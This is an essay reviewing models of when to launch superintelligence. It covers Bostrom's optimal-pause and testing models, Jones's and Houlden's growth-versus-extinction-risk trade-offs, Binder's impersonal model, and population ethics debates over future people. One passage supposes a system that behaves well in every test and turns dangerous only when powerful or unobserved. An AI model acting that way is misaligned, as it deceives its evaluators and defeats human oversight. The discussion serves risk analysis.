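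Bostrom also considers the case where people can speed up the work of building the system. He finds that in many cases it is best to build it as soon as possible and then pause ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), to reach the fast stages of safety research sooner.

Following the first half of that advice can mean launching at a higher risk. Suppose the system would normally take 20 years to build, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year during that time. The best pause once it is built is about 11 months, and the risk at launch is about 10 per cent. If people could have the system today instead, the best plan in the model is to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent.

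In the model, launching at a 26 per cent risk looks better than waiting 20 years for the risk to fall to 10 per cent, because so many people would die during the wait. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, an average person has about a 72 per cent chance of being alive after the early launch and 53 per cent after the late one. At the actual death rate, both chances are around 75 per cent. Hurrying then brings little or no gain in survival, and the case for it rests on discounting and the hope of a better life.

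The model also assumes that the burst of safety progress is just as large whether researchers have had 20 years to prepare for it or none. That seems unlikely, since researchers who had spent that time studying weaker systems would presumably know better what to look for. If so, hurrying to build the system would make the pause that follows less productive.

Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent. That description fits "swift to harbor" but fits "slow to berth" less well, because the second would mean leaving a finished and very valuable system unused for months or years.

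### If death rates change during the pause

The best length for the pause also depends on how mortality changes once very capable AI exists, since such AI might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. If background mortality doubled when the pause began, the best pause for a starting risk of 20 per cent would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

Medical progress would lengthen the best pause. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 at the start of the pause, the best pause from a starting risk of 50 per cent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3, it would be about 15 years. The prospect of better treatments could also justify a longer pause. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years' time,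 and it might make sense to put off the launch until then.

DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that Bostrom's paper models safety progress in great detail but gives longer life without superintelligence only a short discussion and a what-if calculation, and never estimates how likely it is. This is a good objection, because a tenfold fall in background mortality more than triples the wait in the simple model. The chance of such a fall therefore belongs in the main calculation.

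### Testing before launch

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the models so far, people don't know how dangerous a launch would be. When the system is ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers run a test every time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. If the risk at the time of a test is 30 per cent, the system has a 30 per cent chance of failing it.

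The average risk falls from 50 per cent at the start to 40 per cent by the first test, about two months into the pause. If the system passes, the estimate drops to about 24 per cent, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 64 per cent. The researchers then keep working and testing, and launch when the estimate is low enough that waiting longer is not worthwhile.

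With tests, the best launch date depends on their results. In the version where the system already exists and the stages are those in the table above, the average wait would be 1.4 years for a system that began with a 1 per cent risk, 4.9 years for one that began at 50 per cent, and 8.9 years for one that began at 99 per cent. Someone who knew that the risk was 1 per cent would launch at once, so most of the 1.4-year wait comes from having to find out how large the risk is.

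Compared with the best fixed pause, testing in this version lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If the moderate stage brings 10 per cent progress a year instead of 5, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases it improves the expected outcome by only 3 to 4 per cent. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to the tests in his model being rare and insensitive. They separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

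In another respect, the tests detect danger too reliably. In the model, a system with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone would almost certainly fail a test on the first day. A real system might behave well in every test and become dangerous only when it had far more power, or when it could tell that nobody was testing it. Each pass would still count as new evidence of safety in the model, so people following its policy would launch such a system early, and with more confidence than if they had never tested it.

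### How far to trust the waiting times

In the simple formula, expected years of life fall in a straight line as the starting risk, p0, rises. So if people can't learn anything more about that risk before the launch, only their average estimate of it affects how long they should wait. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 or 95 per cent should wait as long as someone who is sure it is 50 per cent.

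Nobody has a good basis for the average. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, a person whose estimate is 5 per cent should launch today, while a person whose estimate is 95 per cent should wait more than 15 years. The formula cannot settle their disagreement, but it does show that they can disagree about the date while agreeing about how safe the system should be.

Steady safety progress is a more doubtful assumption, since nobody knows how much a year of research reduces the risk. In the simple model, enough research eventually removes nearly all of it. But some of the risk might come from things research can't fix, such as a developer using a perfectly obedient system to seize power. Suppose that half of a 50 per cent starting risk is of this kind, and the other half falls by 10 per cent a year. The best wait drops from 9.4 to about 5.6 years, and the risk at launch rises from 18.6 to about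 39 per cent. Under the model, it is then better to launch earlier even though the launch is more dangerous. But for anyone who rejects a 39 per cent risk of extinction on other grounds, the risk that research can't remove would be a reason to deal with that danger first, or not to launch at all.

I most doubt the assumption that the people in charge will act on the test results. Bostrom says the value of testing depends on whether they are willing and able to do so. A company that had spent years building the system would have strong reasons to explain away a failed test, especially if a rival was close behind. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably require its competitors to pause too, and real pauses can go wrong in many other ways.

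People could also wait too long. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might decide "not today", particularly if they were healthy enough to wait a few more decades themselves. The formula doesn't justify endless delay, because p* stays the same while the risk keeps falling and eventually reaches it. But people would have to agree on p* in advance and then stick to it, even though those with the most to lose from waiting would often be too old or ill to have much say.

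## Longer lives against higher incomes

In his models, Bostrom measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Many people who want faster progress also hope it will make everyone much richer. Wealth is a weaker reason than longer life to risk death, because people who already live comfortably gain little from another doubling of their income, and they gain that only if they survive.

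### What a year of life is worth in money

The more we have of something, the less we usually value getting more of it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and for money they measure it with a risk-aversion parameter, γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. People with a high γ are cautious about gambling because winning more money would do them little good.

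To compare money with life, economists look at what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024). That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

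In symbols, this ratio is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where c is yearly consumption, u(c) is the value of living for a year at that level, and u′(c) is the value of one more dollar. Death counts as zero. As people get richer, u′(c) falls and the ratio rises. Setting today's average American consumption at 1 and γ at 2, Jones gets u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 years of consumption today, and would be worth 13 if incomes doubled.

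Health spending fits this pattern. Hall and Jones (2007) argue in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that as people get richer, each additional car or television adds less to their lives, while an extra year in which to enjoy them keeps its value. *Life and Growth*, Jones's summary of his own research, reports that US health spending rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 per cent, and that the share was also rising in every OECD country with data. Hall and Jones projected that the US share would reach 33 per cent by the middle of this century. Ageing populations and expensive hospitals probably explain some of the rise, so it is only moderate evidence about what people value.

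### Running a dangerous technology for a limited time

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with the 2 per cent that Americans have averaged for 150 years. While the AI runs, it has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it and then switch it off for good. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors' income then stays constant.

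If g is the growth rate and δ the hazard rate, another year of use raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and brings a chance δ of losing lives worth v(c) times consumption. People should therefore keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/δ

If the technology brings 10 per cent growth and a hazard rate of 1 per cent, people should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. A year of life is initially worth six, so some use is worthwhile. How much depends on γ, because a higher γ makes the value of life rise faster as incomes grow, and so reach the stopping point sooner.

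| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At a hazard rate of 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of γ. For γ = 1, doubling the hazard rate reduces the best period of use from 40 years to none. Jones says that he made up both hazard rates, so the table illustrates the trade-off but can't be used to decide how long to run a real AI.

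The model also makes AI look better than it should, because it assumes no growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year and spreads the danger over time. For γ just above 1, the best period of use at a 1 per cent hazard rate drops from 37 years to 15. For γ of 2 or 3, people should never use the AI, since ordinary growth is safer and the extra income isn't worth the risk to them.

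Houlden also looks at pausing before the AI is switched on. In one version, AI brings 30 per cent growth and a six-month pause lowers the hazard rate from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either people discount the future slowly or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Otherwise, the harm from getting richer later outweighs the benefit of the extra safety. Houlden's results for longer pauses are less reliable, because in August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind them. The corrected version favours pausing in some additional cases.

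### Why unlimited wealth adds so little

Suppose AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never go above 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make each year only a sixth better. If incomes would otherwise stay where they are, that gain would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent.

Jones's second model gives a lower figure, because incomes would grow even without AI. People choose once between using AI permanently and never using it. If they use it, they face a one-time risk at the start that everyone dies. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Jones also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

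| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, the value of a year of life has no upper limit, and unlimited wealth justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, so he prefers a higher γ. Rejecting an assumption because of its implications is a bit suspicious, but most estimates of how people treat money also put γ above 1.

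The ceiling itself is more doubtful. Houlden mentions an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who points out that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't have bought modern medicine or electronics. New products may keep raising the best life that money can buy. If they raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of about 57 per cent instead of 14 per cent, again assuming that ordinary incomes would otherwise stay frozen. But most of that gain would come from the new products, so it would depend on what AI invented rather than on how fast the economy grew.

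Jones's results also depend on his figure of six for the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and conclude that far less risk is acceptable. They prefer a γ of about 1.5. With 30 per cent growth from AI, 1.75 per cent without it and a 3 per cent discount rate, they would accept a risk of immediate extinction of no more than 0.28 per cent. (Their text gives 0.0028 per cent, but their table shows the higher figure.) With γ at 2, the limit is about 0.001 per cent.

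These limits seem much too low. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption with γ at 1.5, and about 47,000 years with γ at 2. People don't behave as if a year of life were worth that much. If we keep their growth rates, discount rate and γ of 1.5 but use Jones's figure of six years of consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 to about 16 per cent. That is still less than the 45 per cent they get for γ = 1, but it shows that γ alone doesn't determine how much risk people should accept for higher incomes.

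### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent if γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent if γ is 3. As people get richer, extra income soon adds little to their utility, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way because they are the same thing that people stand to lose if the gamble fails. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as "in the same units".

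Longer life accounts for most of the 25 to 30 per cent, and higher income adds only the last few points. At a death rate of 1 per cent and a discount rate of 1 per cent, a person can expect 1/0.02, or 50, discounted years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. The gamble is worth taking for the longer life alone if (1 − x) × 67 is more than 50, so the risk x must be below 25 per cent.

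Jones's calculation is Bostrom's go/no-go calculation with discounting. Without discounting, halving the death rate would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent. With the 1 per cent discount rate and Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, the highest justified risk is about 69 per cent. Jones's result shares the go/no-go model's doubtful assumption that better medicine arrives at once.

Years of life could also have diminishing value, so Bostrom used a γ of 0.26 for them. The health studies behind that figure support a range of 0.15 to 0.35, far below the usual values for money. At 0.26, doubling the length of a life adds 67 per cent to its value, while in Jones's model with γ at 2, doubling someone's income makes each year of life only about 8 per cent more valuable.

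This amount of caution hardly changes the go/no-go result. With no discounting, a γ of 0.26 lowers the threshold from 97 to 93 per cent, and even 0.35 lowers it only to 90. But the studies cover lives of ordinary length, so they don't show whether a 900th year would still be worth much to anyone. Bostrom also tries a formula in which the value of a life does have an upper limit. It gives broadly similar waiting times, though it can imply much more caution when people discount slowly and expect a far better life.

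Even someone who saw no value in any year after the next hundred would have a risk threshold of about 60 per cent. Objections to such thresholds in the go/no-go model therefore have to rest on something other than the diminishing value of years, such as concern for other people.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. When AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical progress, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for γ = 2 from 7 to 3 per cent, because there is more future to lose. When AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent.

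The 91 per cent depends heavily on how Jones sets up the choice. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example, with the same number of births each year and lives twice as long, he gets 50 per cent. Both figures also assume that people who refuse the AI will never get better medicine. If they could get it a century later by a safer route, anyone who cared about the distant future would still get nearly all the benefit by waiting.

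### Paying for safety

People can also give up income to make a technology less dangerous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and works out how much Americans should pay to lower the danger.

If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which by his figures killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. He doesn't claim this was the right amount, but it shows that people will accept large losses of income to avoid a fairly small risk of death.

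How much people should spend on reducing AI risk depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and unlimited spending could remove half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This result gives no weight to future generations. If people also cared about a future population the size of today's, the figure would be 29.5 per cent of GDP.

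Spending 15.8 per cent of US GDP would mean well over $4 trillion a year. That much would probably be hard to spend well, since only a limited number of people can do useful safety research. Jones has no data on how much spending reduces the risk, so he runs the model 10 million times with different guesses about the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 per cent, and it is at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it is zero, either because the risk is tiny or because spending barely reduces it.

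The case for spending something on safety is much stronger than the case for any particular amount. If an extra dollar does little for a rich country's citizens, they have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth, and they lose little by paying for safety.

### Whether everyone's death is just many deaths

Like the go/no-go model, all these results treat the end of humanity as a large number of individual deaths. As Jones put it in slides for a 2025 talk, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", and only the total risk matters. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones admits that many people would see a 10 per cent chance of extinction as different from the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that adopting that view could lower the acceptable risk.

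In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner work out what kind of person should care whether they die alone or with everyone else. A completely selfish person doesn't care, so they discount the future at a rate of about m + M, where m is the yearly chance that an individual dies and M is the yearly chance that humanity dies out.

Someone who cares about their whole family line discounts the future at about M + m − b, the extinction rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. If births just replace deaths, the rate is M. With a death rate of 1 per cent and an extinction rate of 0.1 per cent, a selfish person discounts at 1.1 per cent a year and a family-minded person at 0.1 per cent. The family-minded person's rate is lower because children can continue the family line after any one member dies, but not after extinction.

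This could undo much of Jones's result about longer lives. In one version of the family model, people care only about the average welfare of whoever is alive at the time. Halving individual death rates then has no value, and the acceptable risk falls back to roughly the 5 or 2 per cent that faster growth alone would justify. In another version, people care about the family's total welfare, so longer lives matter a great deal because they make the family larger.

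Neither version describes most people well. Parents who lose a child don't think having another makes up for it, which counts against using the average alone. But most parents also want their family to outlive them. Someone who cares about both their own life and their family's survival should accept less risk than Jones's selfish calculation allows, though nobody has measured how much less.

Growiec and Prettner also find that people who come to think extinction is more likely should become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This effect looks small at plausible extinction rates. A rate of 0.1 per cent a year adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the discount rate, while the danger itself gives people a much larger reason to spend money on avoiding it.

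Another way to make extinction worse than the sum of its deaths is to assume that each additional person adds less value than the one before. The first billion people then matter more than the eighth, and losing the last survivors is worst of all. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) applies this assumption to an AI that brings unlimited wealth and raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. If every additional person counts equally, the acceptable risk of extinction is 52 per cent. If the value of population rises only with its logarithm, the acceptable risk is 36 per cent. With a curve that flattens faster, it is 8 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the wealth, because extra people add almost no value when the population is already in the billions.

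## People alive now and people not yet born

Bostrom's models of the best launch date count only people alive today. More than twenty years earlier, he considered a similar choice between speed and safety, counted future people too, and concluded that safety mattered far more. Both results can be right because they start from different views about whose lives count.

### What a year of delay costs

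Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars, and supposes that ten billion people could live around an average one. That would be 10²³ people at any one time. If each lived for about a century, more than ten trillion lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling those stars. With simulated minds running on star-powered computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

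On the impersonal view, these numbers seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add over a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a sliver of the future while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the settled future would last T years and humanity has a probability P of reaching it. A delay of D years costs about P × D years of that future, and raising P by ΔP gains about ΔP × T years. The delay is worthwhile if

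D < T × ΔP/P

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is just one billion and P is close to 1, a one-point gain in the chance of survival is worth a delay of 10 million years. If P is 50 per cent, it is worth 20 million. Bostrom gives the figure as over 10 million. By the same sum, reaching the stars a year sooner would justify an added extinction risk of no more than about one in a billion. (Writers now often use "astronomical waste" for the loss if humanity never expands at all, according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, but Bostrom's paper used it for the cost of being late.)

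The figure of 10 million years depends on the future being safe once humanity reaches it. If a danger of 0.1 per cent a year continued for ever, humanity could expect to last only another 1,000 years, and adding one percentage point to its chance of survival would be worth a delay of about 10 years. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, preventing extinction is overwhelmingly valuable if future centuries quickly get better and humanity can eliminate most of the risk. So the impersonal case for extreme patience, like the case for speed, needs something like the time of perils hypothesis.

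### Why existing people have more reason to hurry

*Astronomical Waste* also covers the person-affecting view, on which the answer depends on whether anyone now alive could live to see space settled. If nobody could, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else.

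He thought it overconfident to put the chance of some people living that long below about 1 per cent, given how badly people have forecast technology. Those people might gain an enormous amount, perhaps billions of years of experience. They could miss out by dying in a catastrophe, or by dying of old age before the technology arrived. On the impersonal view, their deaths from old age hardly affect the total, since other people would enjoy the future instead. On the person-affecting view, these deaths matter a great deal, and faster progress is the main way to prevent them.

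The person-affecting case for hurrying depends on extra years and resources staying valuable. Bostrom concedes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but thinks advanced technology might give people better uses for their wealth. The case also weakens once people have a reasonable chance of very long lives anyway. According to *Superintelligence 27*, those who hold the person-affecting view should then worry much more about existential risk, because they have more to lose.

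### How long humanity should wait

Binder's 2021 model leaves out the trillions of future lives and asks only how to maximise the chance that humanity survives and achieves its potential. Until the launch, humanity faces a constant extinction hazard rate of δ. The risk of a launch falls over time as in Bostrom's model, and a successful launch removes the danger for good. The chance of success is

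W(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the bracket is the chance that the launch goes well.

Let p be the risk on the day of the launch. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer by about r × p. It also exposes humanity to the background danger, which costs about δ × (1 − p), since dying during the wait makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. The best day is the one on which these are equal:

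r × p = δ × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch, and putting that into p0 × e^(−rt) gives the wait:

p* = δ/(δ + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(δ + r)/δ]

If δ is 0.1 per cent a year and launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch in Binder's model is after about 38 years, when the risk reaches p*, about 0.9 per cent. Under the same assumptions about launch risk, the best time in Bostrom's person-affecting model is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6 per cent. Launching then would lower humanity's chance of success in Binder's model from 95 to 81 per cent.

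On the impersonal view, a single percentage point of survival is worth millions of years of delay, but the best wait is only 38 years because humanity is in danger while it waits. By the 38th year, another year of research makes the launch only about 0.1 points safer, and the background danger during that year lowers the chance of survival by about the same amount.

The result therefore depends heavily on δ, which nobody has measured. The table shows how the result changes with δ when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

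| Yearly extinction risk during the wait | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |
| Natural hazards only (1 in 870,000) | 0.001% | 102 years |

The two models' results differ more when safety progress is slow. If launch risk falls by only 1 per cent a year and δ is 0.1 per cent, the best wait is about 170 years, whereas under the person-affecting model it is best to launch immediately.

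If safety never improves, r is zero and p* is 100 per cent. Binder accepts this implication. Under a constant hazard rate everyone eventually dies, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. But a civilisation facing a risk of 0.1 per cent a year could expect to last another thousand years, and the model gives those years no value. It also rules out reducing the background danger by other means, such as dismantling warheads. These two omissions are the only reason a launch with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone looks sensible.

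A government worried about its own survival would launch at a higher risk than is best for humanity. Binder therefore warns that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making the launch just safe enough for such a government to go ahead. This would leave humanity worse off only if the government would otherwise have waited longer, perhaps because of a treaty. If it was going to launch as soon as the risk fell to a level it would accept, a safer system would still be an improvement.

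### The case for counting only existing people

The two models recommend very different dates, so it matters a lot which view of future people is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Jan Narveson thought we should favour "making people happy" but be neutral about "making happy people". This person-affecting view is appealing because a couple who decide not to have a child haven't let anybody down, since the child never exists to miss out. If nobody would miss out on the future after extinction either, then extinction is bad only for the people it kills.

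Impersonal views also have a well-known problem. The simplest one, the total view, adds up everyone's wellbeing, so it can rank a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller population of very happy people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and most philosophers still find it hard to accept.

Another complaint in the online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper is that the interests of future people would always outweigh those of the living. With 10²³ possible lives at stake, a 1 in 12 trillion chance of securing them would be worth as much as the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. One commenter rejected any moral theory that treats the living as negligible, and said he would do so even if AI were more dangerous than he believed.

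That is a good reason to distrust the total view in extreme cases, but not to ignore future people altogether. We can think that a child born in 2100 matters without thinking that a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²³ children matters more than everyone on Earth.

### The trouble with ignoring future people

The main objection to the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem, which arises because large changes in policy change who is born. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. On the person-affecting view, the people who live in that worse period have no complaint, provided their lives are worth living, because they would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources.

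The same reasoning would justify launching superintelligence recklessly. Suppose one version gave everyone now alive a wonderful life but left the world permanently poorer from the year 2300. Another would take ten years longer to build but would not make the world poorer. If the first were even slightly better for people now alive, the strict person-affecting view would favour it, however badly off people were after 2300. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom accepts that, on this view, changing which people will exist gives us no general moral reason to act. Most people would surely think that the harm after 2300 gives us some reason to wait.

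Some philosophers soften the view with an asymmetry, on which we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. This would count against a launch that might lead to widespread suffering, but it would still give no weight to the loss of a happy future. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the asymmetry is hard to reconcile with expected value theory, the usual way of weighing uncertain outcomes, and arrives at four ways of resolving the conflicts. The difficulty matters here because the debate over faster progress is about uncertain outcomes.

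Thornley (2024) raises a different difficulty in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, using the case of one person splitting into two, as might happen if surgeons could transplant each half of a brain into its own body. In such cases, person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views or turn out not to be very person-affecting. These cases are far-fetched, but they count against the claim that person-affecting views avoid the puzzles of population ethics.

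None of this shows that the total view is right. *Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) finds that every existing theory faces serious objections. Philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy certain lists of plausible principles together, so everyone has to give up something that seems true. But giving up all concern for future people seems like too much, especially in a decision that could prevent all of them from existing.

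### Giving some weight to both

Many people hold a mixed view, on which the lives of existing people matter and so does the survival of humanity. Bostrom's and Binder's models can be combined to show what this implies. Let E(t) be an existing person's expected remaining years in Bostrom's model, and let K be the value of humanity's survival, measured in years of life for each person now alive. The best launch date is then the one that maximises

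E(t) + K × W(t)

The table uses a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, with background mortality of 2.5 per cent and an extinction hazard rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Value of humanity's survival | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bostrom's model) | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 1,400 years for each living person | 16 years | 9% |
| 14,000 years for each living person | 31 years | 1.9% |
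| Nothing else matters (Binder's model) | 38 years | 0.9% |

Someone who cares as much about humanity's survival as about giving everyone alive a 1,400-year life should accept about half the risk that Bostrom's model allows. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the wait in the top row would be about 20 years at the actual death rate.

A person might instead be unsure which view is correct. One common approach is to weight the value each theory assigns to an outcome by the probability that the theory is true, and add up the results. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the choices that the total view recommends, even for someone who thinks the total view is probably false. (The same is true of critical-level views, on which an extra life adds value only if it is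 good enough.) For example, with 10²³ lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion credence in the total view still gives them the weight of 10¹⁴ lives, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive now.

Under this method, the theory with the largest stakes determines the decision, which seems a poor way to deal with doubt. The method also requires a common scale for comparing value across theories, and there is no agreed scale. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that asymmetric views have unlimited stakes, just as the total view does, so the same method could prioritise avoiding future suffering over ensuring humanity's survival.

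Another approach is to imagine a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. A theory can't win there just because it counts a large number of people. The delegates would probably disagree about the launch date, but they should all welcome safety research that works quickly and ordinary research on ageing, because people alive today could then wait longer for a safer launch if ageing research succeeded.

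### Whether Bostrom can set future people aside

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view for future work. Haggstrom calls this "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objected to the paper's reckless-sounding advice, Bostrom could reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half might come too late to matter.

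In a note introducing the online version, Bostrom says he had planned to include the impersonal analysis but left it out because the paper was already so long, and that he might never write it. In the discussion that followed, he said he was not claiming that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he would endorse it after taking everything into account. He thought it might still be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it helps to study a complicated subject one part at a time. He pointed out that most of his earlier papers had studied the impersonal view in the same way.

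This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics. Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't fully accept, and the paper states its scope in the introduction. It also says that its results do not support any particular policy on their own. But one critic in the discussion noted that some of its most memorable lines carry no such qualification. The paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, but the analogy is at best appropriate for people who care only about those now alive. Binder's formula fits on one line and cuts the acceptable risk from 18.6 to 0.9 per cent, so leaving it out matters more than Bostrom's concern about length suggests.

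Haggstrom has a further objection that works even on a person-affecting view. Existing people, himself included, care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers people's concern only for others who are alive now, and he expects old people's concern for the young and young people's concern for the old to roughly cancel out. Nothing similarly offsets a wish for humanity to continue. If satisfying people's wishes is part of what is good for them, extinction is bad for existing people in a way that Bostrom's models leave out.

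The strength of that wish is unclear. One of Bostrom's critics asked readers to imagine that everybody became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and expected almost any politician to call this a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible people. Another commenter cited survey research in which people asked plainly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. These replies show that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but not that they are indifferent. In the table of mixed views, even a moderate concern for humanity makes a clear difference.

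### If earlier generations had taken the gamble

The same critic argued that Bostrom's reasoning would also have led earlier generations to risk everything on remote chances of immortality, since they were all going to die too. If they had followed it, the critic thought, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Suppose every generation can try an elixir that has a 1 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life, a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise does nothing. For people with 40 years left, trying it raises life expectancy to 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.97 × 40, or about 53 years. A generation that cares only about its own years should therefore try it. But if generation after generation does so, there is a two in three chance that the elixir will kill everyone before it works.

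The objection is less convincing as history, because medieval alchemists had no elixir with a 1 per cent chance of working and no means of killing everyone. A defender of Bostrom could say that superintelligence is the first technology for which the gamble makes sense, and that success would remove the need for further gambles. A strict believer in the person-affecting view could also point out that a medieval generation that wiped itself out would not have wronged us, because we would never have existed.

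That last reply is consistent but very hard to believe. Nearly everyone alive today would think it outrageous if people in 1300 had risked all later history for a small chance of living longer. If that gamble would have been wrong partly because it ignored us, a similar gamble today could be wrong because it ignores people not yet born.

### Whether the far future is too hard to predict

Critics of longtermism often say that nobody can predict the effects of our actions millions of years from now, so we should concentrate on helping people we can reach. This is the first objection Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley address in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, and it is convincing for most actions. Someone who built a railway in 1850 changed which people exist today, but could not have known whether those people would be better or worse off for it.

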